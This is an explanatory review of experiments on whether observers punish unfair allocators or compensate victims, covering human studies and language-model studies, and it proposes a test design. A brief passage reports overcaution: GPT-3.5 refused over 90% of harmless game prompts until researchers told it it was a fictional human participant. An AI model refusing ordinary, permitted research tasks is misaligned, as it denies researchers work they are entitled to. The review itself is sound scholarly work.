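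Jordan and colleagues used these ratios for punishment when they simulated populations in which successful strategies spread through inheritance or imitation. Signallers evolved to punish when punishment was the only signal available. When they could also help, they punished less as helping became more informative, but helping remained common.

### Tests with real partners

Jordan and colleagues then tested the model with a trust game. The chooser sends money to the signaller, the experimenter triples it, and the signaller decides how much to send back. Beforehand, signallers had a chance to punish a player who refused to share, a chance to share money themselves (which the researchers call helping), or both, with different people each time. Choosers could base the amount they sent on what the signaller had done. Each of the three versions had about 400 pairs.

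| Signal | Other signal possible? | Share who sent it | Extra trust they received | Extra money they returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing | No | 41% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punishing | Yes | 30% | 4 points | None |
| Helping | No | 81% | 39 points | 25 points |
| Helping | Yes | 82% | 37 points | 22 points |

The last two columns show the difference, in percentage points, between people who sent the signal and people who could have but did not. When punishing was the only signal available, punishers were more trustworthy than non-punishers, and choosers trusted them more. When signallers could also help, punishing barely predicted how much they would return.

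Choosers might also have sent more to punishers because they feared retaliation. In a further experiment, choosers made offers in an ultimatum game, where choosers benefit from being generous to someone who retaliates. Punishers received only 3 points more than non-punishers in this game, compared with 16 more in the trust game, so fear of retaliation was probably not the main reason.

In this experiment, the helpers were allocators sharing their own money with recipients whom nobody had wronged, so they weren't compensating victims. Sharing as an allocator also closely resembles returning money in a trust game, so it is unsurprising that one predicts the other so well. Compensation might be a weaker signal of how much someone will return.

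Raihani and Bshary (2015) had already reported the finding in their title, *Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so*. They distinguish two ways punishers might benefit. Future partners may cooperate because they fear a tough punisher, or bystanders may help a punisher whose act seems just and concerned for others. Comparing punishers with helpers matters for the second way, because a punisher who looks admirable beside someone who did nothing may look less so beside someone who helped.

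A punisher's reputation also depends on whether the punisher was a victim. *The Evaluation of Second- and Third-Party Punishers* reports two studies with 234 students in which people thought well of punishers in a third-party game but not in a public goods game, where free-riding on a common fund harms the punishers too.

*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) tested compensation itself, with real money and 2,253 online participants. Allocators had 50 cents and gave the recipient either 25 cents or 5. Observers also had 50 cents. Some could pay to punish an unfair allocator, and others could pay to help the recipient. Each cent they spent took one cent from the allocator or gave one cent to the recipient. An observer then played a trust game with a bystander.

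Observers spent more on helping than on punishing, and more on either when the bystander would know about it. Bystanders who could choose between two observers tended to pick the one who had spent more, especially on helping. Observers who spent more on either response also returned more in the trust game. Helping and punishing differed most as signals when observers chose not to do them. Observers who gave the recipient nothing were more likely to be untrustworthy than those who declined to punish. This fits the model, in which failing to help can count heavily against someone. Declining to punish is probably too common to reveal much, since 58% of observers who could punish a selfish allocator chose not to.

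These results support both halves of the signalling account, although only about half of the observers and bystanders answered every comprehension question correctly. No observer had to choose between compensating and punishing, so the experiment does not show what people infer when someone compensates Rick and chooses not to punish Mark.

### Choosing one response over the other

Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, ran 24 studies of that choice with 21,296 online participants. In their basic game, A and B each had 100 cents, and A could take 50 from B. An observer could then spend 10 cents either to take 50 from A or to give 50 to B. Most participants imagined the game rather than playing it for money.

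In the first study, 1,002 people learned which response the observer had chosen and rated the observer's character. They rated compensators as more trustworthy and moral than punishers, though they did not rate punishers badly. Even participants who would have punished rated compensators higher, but by a smaller margin. In another study, participants thought compensators were more generous than punishers, although each had spent 10 cents.

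The advantage did not extend to every trait, since participants who would have punished thought punishers more competent. But when 203 people had to guess what a moral or an immoral observer would do, 76% expected the moral one to compensate and 93% expected the immoral one to punish. An immoral observer would presumably keep the money instead, but the question did not offer that option.

The preference for compensators held when the amount taken rose from 50 cents to $5,000, and in five other cases, including a financial fraud, campus bicycle thefts and the Darfur crisis. However, participants in a pilot study about a violent attack in a park showed no clear preference between an observer who caught the attacker and one who helped the victim. Compensators may therefore have less of an advantage when the violator is still dangerous.

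People do not necessarily hand over money to someone they rate well, so Dhaliwal and colleagues also asked participants whom they would choose as a partner in a trust game, how much they would send and how much they would return.

| Question | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which observer would you choose as a partner? | 405 | More people chose the compensator |
| How much would you send? (observer had two options) | 981 | No clear difference overall (p = .053) |
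| How much would you send? (observer had four options) | 1,067 | More to compensators than to punishers |
| How much would you return? | 1,006 | Compensators returned about 5% more (p = .042) |
| How much would you return? (repeat) | 950 | Compensators returned about 2% more (not significant) |

In the first of the two studies on sending money, participants sent more to whoever had acted as they would have. Those who favoured punishment sent more to punishers, even though people with the same preference had rated compensators as more trustworthy. Dhaliwal and colleagues did not expect this, and tentatively suggest that people who favour punishment may worry that compensation leaves victims open to further exploitation and makes the group less likely to follow moral norms.

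The last two rows test whether the signal is honest, meaning that compensators really are more trustworthy. If they are, the difference in this game is tiny. People seem to think compensators and punishers differ much more in character than they do in how much money they would return. The money was imaginary, so the difference with real money could be larger or smaller.

Personality questionnaires gave a stronger result. In a study of 644 people, participants imagined leading an organisation in which a manager had wrongly denied someone a promotion. Those who would compensate the victim scored lower on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy than those who would fire the manager. The difference in psychopathy was large, at about one standard deviation. Careless answers could explain part of it. Only 26% of participants chose punishment, so people clicking at random would be overrepresented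 among the punishers, and if they also agreed with questionnaire statements indiscriminately, they would score higher on all three traits. Participants had to pass comprehension questions, which should have removed some of the careless respondents.

### Norms and the audience

When 204 participants predicted how others would judge them, those who had chosen to compensate the victim expected higher ratings for character than those who had chosen to punish. Even so, 39% chose to punish. In a separate study, three-quarters of all participants and 76% of those who punished thought the victim would want compensation. Most punishers therefore believed they were not doing what the victim would have liked best.

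Beliefs about what other people do can change whether someone compensates or punishes. Dhaliwal and colleagues split 605 participants into three groups. They told one group that most earlier participants had punished, told another that most had compensated, and told the third nothing about earlier participants. If the groups were equal in size, the reported test statistics imply that about 63% compensated without any information, 65% after hearing that most people compensate, and 50% after hearing that most people punish. Participants seem to have already assumed that compensation was normal, so hearing this made little difference.

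The reputation people want matters even more. In the workplace study, 74% of participants chose to compensate the victim. That share rose to 78% when they wanted to seem like a warm, caring leader, but fell to 39% when they wanted to seem tough and competent. Punishment can thus be the better choice for someone who wants others to respect or fear them. This may be one reason people still punish when compensation would earn them more trust.

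### What unfairness costs the allocator

Whether a response prevents further unfairness depends on what Mark expects to lose. He gains $30 by keeping $80 instead of $50. If an observer will take L dollars from him with probability q, his expected loss is q × L. If Mark cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, he will split evenly only if this loss exceeds $30. An observer can take at most $80, so even the threat of losing all of it deters him only if the probability is above 30/80, or 37.5%.

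In van Doorn and colleagues' hypothetical games, far fewer people than that punished a single unfair division. When participants could also compensate the victim, 3.9% punished, so Mark could expect to lose about $3 even if every punisher took everything he had. Without that option, 15.7% punished and he could expect to lose at most about $12.50, so keeping $80 was still profitable.

More observers would change this. If each one decides independently and every punisher takes all $80, three observers are enough to deter Mark when they can only punish, because there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will. When they can also compensate the victim, it takes twelve. Real observers might not act independently, since each might leave the punishing to someone else.

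Leliveld's observers, who apparently believed the money was real, came much closer to deterring an unfair allocator. In the experiment where they had to choose one response, 35.6% punished, just short of the 37.5% needed for deterrence. In the other experiment, they spent enough to take an average of about 43 chips from the allocator when they could only punish, and about 30 when they could also compensate. The allocator gained 30 chips by keeping 80 instead of 50, so adding the option to compensate lowered the average penalty from well above the gain to roughly equal to it. However, only 22 people had both options, and the true losses would be smaller if some observers spent more than they needed to take all 80 chips.

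Compensation cannot deter Mark, because it costs him nothing. If restitution only makes him return the extra $30, he still loses nothing by dividing the money unfairly. At worst he ends up with the $50 he would have had from an even split, and if nobody catches him he keeps the full $80. Restitution therefore cannot deter a selfish allocator unless it is certain or comes with a further penalty.

### When compensation makes unfairness easier

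Compensation could even encourage unfairness in an allocator who cares about the recipient. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take less care to avoid a loss when somebody else will cover it. If Mark expects the observer to compensate Rick, he may feel less guilty about keeping $80.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives a sense of how large the effect might be. Suppose Mark compares himself only with Rick, and each dollar he is ahead of Rick takes 0.6 off the value of his payoff (β = 0.6). Keeping $80 is then worth 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 44 to him, less than the 50 he gets from an even split, so he shares. If an observer will raise Rick's payoff to $80 with probability q, keeping $80 is worth 80 − 36 × (1 − q), which exceeds 50 once q is above one in six, or about 17%. In van Doorn and colleagues' pooled baseline, 39% of observers compensated. Even if only half of them made up the whole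 gap, q would be about 20%, and Mark would keep the $80.

This calculation assumes that Mark cares about Rick's final payoff and not about having treated him fairly. Someone who thinks it is wrong to take more than half has no reason to change his mind just because a stranger might compensate the victim.

Charness, Cobo-Reyes and Jiménez (2007), in *An investment game with third-party intervention*, measured how people behave when they expect an observer to respond. In their version of the trust game, a sender and a responder each started with 10 points. The responder received three times what the sender gave up and decided how much to return, so the responder was in much the same position as an allocator. In two of the three treatments, an observer with 40 points could then intervene. Each point the observer spent took three from the responder or, in one treatment, gave three to the sender.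 Participants elected the observers, which the researchers hoped would make them feel more responsible.

| Average points | No observer | Observer can punish | Observer can punish, compensate or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by the sender | 3.73 | 6.02 | 6.14 |
| Returned by the responder | 4.65 | 8.33 | 6.99 |
| Returned for each point sent | 1.11 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Spent by the observer on punishment | – | 1.45 | 1.03 |
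| Spent by the observer on compensation | – | – | 0.86 |

Responders returned more when an observer could punish them, partly because senders had sent them more, but they also returned more of the same amount sent. Senders seem to have expected higher returns, since they sent over 60% more in both treatments with an observer than without one.

Responders returned less when the observer could also compensate the sender. Charness and colleagues had predicted this and suggest two reasons for it. Responders may have expected less punishment, and the average penalty did fall, from about 4.4 points to 3.1. They may also have felt less responsible for the sender once the observer could make up the loss, which Charness calls responsibility alleviation. Only the second reason is moral hazard in the sense of the calculation above.

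The evidence for this decline is weak. The difference between the two treatments was not significant (p = .104), and the analysis pooled three decisions from each person, which makes the results look more certain than they are. There were only 14 groups in one treatment and 12 in the other. Charness and colleagues also had no treatment in which the observer could only compensate. Responders in such a treatment would have no punishment to fear, so if they returned less than responders with no observer, moral hazard would be the likely reason.

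Chen, Lian and Zheng (2023), in *Self-serving reward and punishment*, cite earlier experiments in which rewarding generous people seemed to promote social norms less effectively than punishing selfish ones. These experiments do not settle whether compensating victims reduces later unfairness, because a reward gives an allocator a reason to be generous, while compensation goes to the recipient, and only after the allocator has been unfair.

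The evolutionary simulations by Jordan and colleagues compare punishing and helping as ways to attract partners. They include deterrence only as a benefit that can reduce the punisher's net loss from punishing, so they also don't show which response leaves a group with less unfairness.

### Trust against deterrence

An observer who wants to be trusted will often do better to compensate Rick, while one who wants to stop Mark from treating someone else unfairly has more reason to punish him. Dhaliwal and colleagues consider a similar conflict, in which each person gains more from compensating but the group gains more from having members who punish. They doubt that competition between groups could explain why people punish, because it would have to outweigh what each individual gains by leaving punishment to others.

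There is fairly strong evidence that people who compensate victims get better ratings of character and are more likely to be chosen as partners. The evidence that they are sent more money is less consistent, and the evidence that they deserve the extra trust is weak. Compensation does not lower a selfish allocator's payoff, as simple arithmetic shows. Charness and colleagues provide direct evidence that a threat of punishment can improve behaviour, but the threat made little difference to how much allocators gave in Fehr and Fischbacher's game. The claim that offering compensation makes people less fair rests on a small and uncertain difference.

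The ratings may also understate how much people value punishers who protect them. In the basic game used by Dhaliwal and colleagues, a punisher took 50 cents from A, the same amount A had taken from B. A selfish player would therefore keep taking unless punishment was certain, so participants had little reason to credit punishers with preventing anything. The workplace study is a better test because firing the manager protects other employees. Participants still rated a leader who only fired the manager as less trustworthy (5.80 out of 9) than one who only compensated the victim (7.50).

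A leader who did both scored 7.65, not significantly different from compensation alone. The economic games gave a similar result, but only when observers repaid the victim's whole loss. Observers who spent 20 cents to do this and take 50 cents from A had as good a reputation as those who only repaid the victim. Observers who split 10 cents between the two responses, and so repaid only half the loss, had a worse reputation.

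An observer with enough money can therefore punish without losing trust, as long as they repay the victim first. If the observer has $50 and each dollar they spend adds or removes $3, bringing Rick up to $50 costs $10 and taking all of Mark's $80 costs another $26.67. To be deterred from an unfair split, Mark would still have to believe that the chance of meeting such an observer was above 37.5%.

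## What language models do in the observer's place

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also play the observer. A researcher describes the game in a written prompt, and the model replies with what it would do. Several teams have tried this, but their models could only punish the allocator or accept the division. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which the model could also compensate the recipient. The results therefore show whether a model will pay to punish, as Fehr and Fischbacher's results did for people, but not whether it would choose to help the victim instead.

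Two studies from 2026 come close to testing whether a model observing an unfair division would help the victim or punish the violator. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, had models play a point-sharing game in small groups and examined how they reacted to a betrayal. A public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or restitution did, but an uninvolved model might still prefer a different response. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines when models apologise and offer compensation, but the compensation comes from the offender, which makes it restitution.

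### Punish or accept

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people. In each round, an allocator and a recipient had earned 30 points together, and the allocator kept between 15 and 20 of them. The observer had 10 points and could pay to reduce the allocator's payoff to zero, at a price that varied from 0 to 9 points. This left the recipient's payoff unchanged. There were 60 rounds, one for each combination of the six divisions and ten prices, and each round had a new pair of simulated players.

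The agents came from four models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models have replaced all four. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the main study, Liu and colleagues used each model to create one agent for each of 1,017 human participants. In the prompt, they gave each agent its human counterpart's age, gender and scores on personality questionnaires, and told it to forget that it was an AI. They also ran the models without these personas.

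| | Rounds punished, with personas | Rounds punished, without personas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 85% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 83% |

All four models punished about twice as often as people did, or more. The personas do not explain this, since removing them left punishment about the same or raised it.

An observer who punished every unequal division and no equal one would punish in 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83%. DeepSeek's two models punished at that rate without personas. Liu and colleagues report that the models' punishment jumped at the first step away from equality, from 15:15 to 16:14, and then stayed high. People's punishment rose more gradually as the division became less equal. GPT-3.5 punished in more than 83% of rounds, so it must have punished some equal divisions too.

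People were also more sensitive to cost than the models were, although each point was worth only 0.01 yuan to them. To estimate what drove each group's decisions, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict them and calculated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Cost accounted for 31% of the total contribution for people and 11% to 28% for the models. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, which is hard to explain as any kind of preference.

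The points were only numbers in a prompt, so the models lost nothing by spending them. This probably doesn't fully explain their choices, because Van Doorn and colleagues' participants also spent imaginary money, and only 15.7% of them punished when they had no other way to respond.

### More than a dislike of inequality

Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot account for punishment on this scale. In a 16:14 division, the observer, with 10 points, is 6 behind the allocator and 4 behind the recipient, a total of 10. Paying 6 points to punish leaves the observer with 4, ahead of the allocator but now 10 behind the recipient. The observer has lost 6 points without reducing the total disadvantage. Under the formula, nobody would pay that much after a 16:14 division, however much they mind being behind.

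The same calculation for every division gives the highest price that could ever be worth paying:

| Division | Punishment can be worthwhile below | Prices that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 15:15 | 5 points | 5 of 10 |
| 16:14 | 6 points | 6 of 10 |
| 17:13 | 7 points | 7 of 10 |
| 18:12 | 8 points | 8 of 10 |
| 19:11 | 9 points | 9 of 10 |
| 20:10 | 10 points | 10 of 10 |

The most envious observer possible would punish in at most 45 of the 60 rounds (75%), including some with even splits. When given personas, every model except o3-mini punished more often than that.

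Punishing a 16:14 division replaces the allocator's lead of 2 points with a lead of 14 for the recipient, so a wish to narrow the gap between the other two players does not explain the punishment either. The models seem to have followed a rule about the allocator's behaviour, with little regard for the payoffs. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest that the models had learned to treat "punish unfairness" as the correct answer.

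The prompt may have encouraged such a rule by describing an allocation of exactly 15 points as possibly fair and other allocations as "not absolutely fair". A model that took this literally would put 16:14 in the same category as 20:10. The human participants apparently received much the same instructions and didn't react as sharply, but models may follow the wording more closely than people do.

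The options also made any punishment severe. Liu and colleagues' observers had to take everything from the allocator or nothing, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher's could choose how many points to deduct. Most Swiss students would probably have thought 16 points excessive for an allocator who took one more than half. A model that would have chosen a small penalty after a 16:14 division would count as a harsh punisher if it punished at all.

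### Answers outside the menu

GPT-3.5 initially refused more than 90% of the prompts, with replies such as "I can't help with that request". Liu and colleagues then added a message telling it that it was a fictional human participant in a hypothetical task with no real consequences, and the refusals almost disappeared. Its punishment rate of 86% therefore comes from a model that would usually have declined to take part without that message. The refusals were probably a reaction to the task as a whole, so they do not show that GPT-3.5 objected to punishing.

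The researchers also discarded any answer in the wrong format and asked the model again. This is a sensible way to collect almost 800,000 decisions, but it would have excluded any proposal to give the recipient some points. Discarded answers could be worth reading in an experiment like this because they may show what a model would do if nobody restricted its choices.

### Asking about emotions

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether emotions guide a model's choices. After seeing each division, and again after deciding, agents and people rated how positive or negative they felt, from −100 to 100, and how strongly.

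| | Rating after an unfair division, compared with people's | Correlation between this rating and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | −.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 points lower | −.10 |
| o3-mini | 26 points lower | −.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 points lower | −.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 points lower | −.62 |

A negative correlation means that worse feelings went with more punishment. In three of the models, this correlation was much stronger than in people. As punishment became more expensive, emotion explained less of the effect of unfairness on people's decisions, but more of its effect on o3-mini's and R1's decisions.

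The researchers ran the same rounds without asking about feelings to find out whether the ratings affected the decisions. Both people and models punished more when they had to rate their feelings. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, V3 and R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. The effect in people was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations among the 76 in this comparison. Another 66 people solved simple sums instead of rating their feelings, and this did not change how often they punished.

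Liu and colleagues interpret the increase as the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models. Asking for ratings did change the decisions, but it is less clear that it brought out an emotional state in the models. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece influences the next. Once it has written −40 for its feelings about a division, punishment becomes the more consistent way to continue, whether or not the number describes anything inside the model. The researchers report arithmetic control results only for people, so they do not show whether a neutral question would also have changed the models' answers.

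The prompt also included a sample answer to show the required format, in which the observer felt negative about the division (−33), punished the allocator and then felt positive (24). When V3, o3-mini and R1 punished, their ratings also went from negative to positive on average. They were not simply copying the sample, because their first rating was usually positive when they accepted a division. But the sample could have strengthened the link between negative feelings and punishment. People had no reason to see it, since they gave their ratings by clicking on a grid. The shorter prompt without ratings also used punishment as its sample answer, so the sample may have raised punishment in both conditions. Repeating the experiment with "accept" as the sample answer half the time could test this.

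### Reasoning, price and punishment

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave models a simpler decision with more neutral wording. The model and two other participants, B and C, each started with 100 points. B then took points from C, so that C lost 50 and B gained 30. The model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from B, or do nothing. In the prompt, they labeled these choices Option A and Option B and never mentioned punishment or fairness.

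Li and Shirado asked each model 100 times. They also had each model play several other games, including a dictator game, a public goods game (where it could pay into a fund that benefited the whole group) and a game in which it was the victim and could punish at the same price.

| Model | Share given as dictator | Contributed to the fund | Punished as victim | Punished as observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
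| GPT-4o | 50% | 96 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 2 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 23 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0 of 100 | 79 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

As observers, all six models punished in most of the trials, so a high rate of punishment doesn't require the word "punish" or a request to report emotions. The low price of punishing probably helped. If Fehr and Schmidt's estimates of how strongly different people dislike inequality are right, their formula predicts that 70% of human observers would also punish here, because spending 6 points cuts B's lead over the observer from 30 points to 6.

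Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models punished as observers. It reduced punishment in the OpenAI and Google models. Li and Shirado think o1 was acting in its own economic interest, since it also gave and contributed less. But R1 punished slightly more often than V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished more often when its "extended thinking" was on. Liu and colleagues' results are also mixed. Of their two reasoning models, o3-mini punished clearly less often than the other models, while R1 was close to V3.

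R1 never contributed to the common fund, but it paid to punish B every time. A general willingness to make sacrifices for others cannot explain both results. Punishing was also only weakly related to helping in the human experiments, so a model's generosity may be a poor guide to how often it will punish, and vice versa.

GPT-4o punished almost every time as an observer but only 13 times as a victim, while Fehr and Fischbacher's victims punished more heavily than their observers did. However, in Li and Shirado's observer game B took something from C, whereas in the victim game the model's partner had only failed to share. GPT-4o's choices may have depended more on the type of offence than on who suffered the loss.

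Punishment was always Option A, and models sometimes favour an option because of its label or position. Li and Shirado did not include a version in which B left C alone, so they cannot say how often the models would have chosen Option A without any offence. Such a bias does not seem to explain GPT-4o's choices, since it usually rejected Option A when it was the victim, but it could have raised the punishment rate for other models. The 100 answers come from the same model reading the same prompt, so they show how consistent its answers are and cannot be read like a survey of 100 different people.

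### Punishment within a group

Other experiments let models punish members of their own group. The punisher gains or loses depending on what the others contribute, so these results are not evidence about observers. But they show that a model's willingness to pay for punishment need not reflect a concern for fairness.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports on eleven models playing a public goods game with punishment. The median model punished at least once in 97% of its runs. The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions tended to fall (a correlation of −.84). Two small Qwen models never punished, and their contributions did not change. With only eleven models, it is hard to say whether punishment discouraged contributions or falling contributions provoked more punishment.

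In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the more a group member contributed, the more punishment they tended to receive from the models, although a larger model with 32 billion parameters leaned towards punishing low contributors. The pattern was already present in the first round, so it cannot be revenge for earlier punishment, which can explain why people sometimes punish generous group members too. A program converted the models' written answers into numbers, and errors in that step may have affected some of the results.

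Liu and colleagues' experiment is stronger in this respect because it included even splits. Three of the models they tested usually accepted even splits and punished unequal ones, so those models were at least responding to the division.

Models can also decide what kinds of punishment a group should have. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and wrote their own rules in three simulated environments. None of the 30 discussions produced a rule under which an agent would give up some of its own resources to reduce another agent's payoff. The agents proposed many penalties but expected the simulation or an overseer to impose them. This resembles a preference for fines collected by an authority over punishment by neighbours. It also suggests that models in other experiments often use costly punishment partly because researchers offer them that option.

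### Newer models

These rates may not apply to newer models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. One was a third-party punishment game, again with no option for the observer to compensate the victim. For the fairness games, Affonso lists two measures, how much players offered and how often they rejected an offer, and neither shows how often an observer punished.

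Cooperation rates show that one model can behave very differently from another. They ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. Nine of the most capable models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their individual figures are less certain, but the differences are very large. If punishment varies nearly as much, o3-mini's behaviour is weak evidence of how OpenAI's current models would act. A newer model's cooperation rate can't be used to predict whether it would punish either, since R1 never contributed to the common fund but always punished as an observer.

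### What a high rate of punishment means

When the only options are to punish or accept an unfair division, the language models tested so far punish more than the people Liu and colleagues compared them with. This does not establish that language models are more punitive than people, because a model that prefers punishing to doing nothing might still prefer compensating the victim to either.

An experiment like Li and Shirado's, where a model can only punish or do nothing, can't show whether the model would rather compensate the victim. Suppose two models both value punishing at 2 and doing nothing at 0, but one values compensation at 3 and the other at 1. If they choose whatever they value most, both will punish every time, however many trials are run. Once compensation is available, the first will always compensate, while the second will still always punish. The first model is a realistic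 possibility, because people in van Doorn and colleagues' experiment punished much less once they could compensate the victim.

A high rate of punishment actually reveals less about whether a model prefers compensation than a low rate does. If a new option can only draw choices away from the existing ones, a model's punishment rate on the short menu is the most it could be on the longer menu. For GPT-4o as an observer, that leaves anything from 0% to 98%. For o1, the maximum is 59%. (The assumption is reasonable but not guaranteed, since people sometimes choose an option more often when it has a less attractive alternative beside it.)

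However, most people who would have compensated the victim did nothing when that option was missing, while GPT-4o did nothing in only 2 of 100 trials. If GPT-4o does prefer compensation, it must fall back on punishment far more often than people do. That may be plausible for a system that tends to look for the correct answer and treats doing nothing as the wrong one, but nobody has tested it.

The hints we have about what models would choose conflict. Li and Shirado's models all gave a substantial share to a stranger as dictators, even though they lost a point for each one they gave. They were therefore willing to help someone with less when they had the option. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback encourages such generosity, and it might carry over to victims of unfairness. But three of Liu and colleagues' models rated their feelings higher after punishing than after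 accepting an unfair division, and they punished even when the recipient was only one point short of half. There was hardly any loss to repair in those rounds, so an interest in repair does not explain why they gave up as much as 9 points to take everything from the allocator.

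## How to test which response an AI agent prefers

To test directly what GPT-4o would do with a third option, researchers could describe Mark and Rick's game, give the model the option to compensate Rick as well as the option to punish Mark, and count its answers. The count alone would be hard to interpret. A model might compensate because every dollar turns into three, because it gives money to anyone who appears in a prompt, or because of how one prompt described the choice. The test needs extra conditions to tell these explanations apart.

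### Four menus

Suppose Mark keeps $80 of $100 and gives Rick $20. The model has $50, and any response costs it $10. Punishment takes $30 from Mark, compensation gives Rick $30, and restitution moves $15 from Mark to Rick. All three responses narrow the gap between Mark and Rick from $60 to $30, so a wish to narrow the gap cannot explain why a model prefers one response over the others. Each trial starts a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

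| Menu | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Punish or keep | How often the model punishes when it cannot help Rick |
| Compensate or keep | How often it helps when it cannot punish Mark |
| Punish, compensate or keep | Which response it prefers |
| Punish, compensate, restitution or keep | Whether it would rather have Mark pay for Rick's loss |

The first menu repeats the existing experiments on models. The second menu helps to interpret a low rate of compensation on the third. If a model compensates in 10% of trials when it can also punish, but in 90% when it cannot, it is willing to help Rick but prefers to punish Mark. If the rate is 10% on both menus, it has little interest in helping.

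Offering restitution tests whether a model that chose compensation did so to spare Mark. Rick gains only half as much from restitution as from compensation, so if the model switches to restitution, its choice must depend on something besides Rick's payoff. Many people in Lotz and colleagues' experiment both punished and compensated, so a follow-up could also let the model divide its $10 between punishment and compensation.

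### Keeping the total constant

A concern for the total payoff could also lead a model to prefer compensation at 1:3, so researchers should change the two effectiveness ratios separately. If they raised both from 1:1 to 1:3 at once, they could not tell whether a model was responding to the extra money for Rick or the extra loss for Mark.

Compensation at 1:1 leaves the total unchanged. Punishment can do the same if the fine and the observer's payment both go to an uninvolved fourth player, Ana, who also starts with $50.

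| Observer spends $10 on | Mark | Rick | Observer | Ana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $80 | $20 | $50 | $50 | $200 |
| Compensation at 1:1 | $80 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $200 |
| Punishment at 1:1 | $70 | $20 | $40 | $50 | $180 |
| Punishment at 1:1, with the money going to Ana | $70 | $20 | $40 | $70 | $200 |

Compensating Rick costs the same as fining Mark and giving the money to Ana. Both options narrow the gap between Mark and Rick by $10, and neither destroys any money. If a model still prefers compensation, it must be for some other reason. One possible reason is that Ana has no claim to the money, so some trials could divide the fine among a hundred players instead.

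### Fair divisions

The test also needs trials in which Mark splits the money evenly, because 22.8% of people "compensated" the recipient even then. Subtracting the rates after fair divisions from the rates after unfair ones gives a better measure of the response to unfairness. In the same experiment by van Doorn and colleagues, unfairness increased compensation and punishment by similar amounts, 16 and 18 percentage points, though Mark had been unfair several times.

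In another control, a computer could divide the money 80–20 at random. Rick is as badly off as before, but Mark has done nothing wrong. A model that compensates Rick just as often in this case is responding to Rick's low payoff rather than to Mark's behaviour.

### Displacement

Two measures summarise the results. Displacement is the share of punishment that disappears when compensation becomes available:

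displacement = (punishment without compensation − punishment with it) / punishment without it

For people, this is (15.7 − 3.9) / 15.7, or about 75%. But only 16 people punished in one group and 4 in the other, so a rough 95% interval runs from 28% to 91%.

Some answers will go to any added option. A model that chose at random would punish in half the trials with two options and a third of the trials with three, so punishment would fall by a third, a displacement of 33%. If would-be punishers and would-be keepers switch to compensation at the same rate, displacement equals the share of all answers that go to compensation, which was 37.3% for people. A displacement of 75% suggests that those who would otherwise have punished were especially likely to choose compensation, but the interval is too wide to rule out 37%.

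### The indifference ratio

Researchers can measure the strength of a preference, which displacement does not show, by making compensation less effective until the model chooses it only as often as punishment. The indifference ratio is the effectiveness of punishment divided by that of compensation at that point. If a model is equally likely to choose punishment at 1:3 and compensation at 1:1, its indifference ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 means that the model prefers compensation when both are equally effective.

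When van Doorn and colleagues offered people these prices, 28 compensated and 11 punished, so the group's indifference ratio was probably above 3. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies a ratio of β/α for the first dollar, which cannot exceed 1 because they assume β ≤ α. Caring about the total payoff could also raise the ratio, so researchers should also measure it with the fine going to Ana.

Some models may have no indifference ratio. If a model chooses compensation at every price, the researchers can only report that the ratio lies beyond the range they tested. If its choices switch back and forth as the price changes, a single number would be misleading.

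### What a model can pay with

People in these games give up money they could have spent. A model has no money of its own, so "cost" could mean several things. The last meaning in the table involves a principal, the person or organisation an agent works for.

| Cost | How to impose it | Why a model might refuse to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a prompt | Say that responding costs 10 points | It treats a higher number as the goal |
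| Task score | Grade the agent on the points it has left | Paying lowers its grade |
| Compute budget | Take away text or tool calls it needs for other work | It might not finish that work |
| Principal's money | Let it spend its principal's funds | It may have no authority to spend them on strangers |

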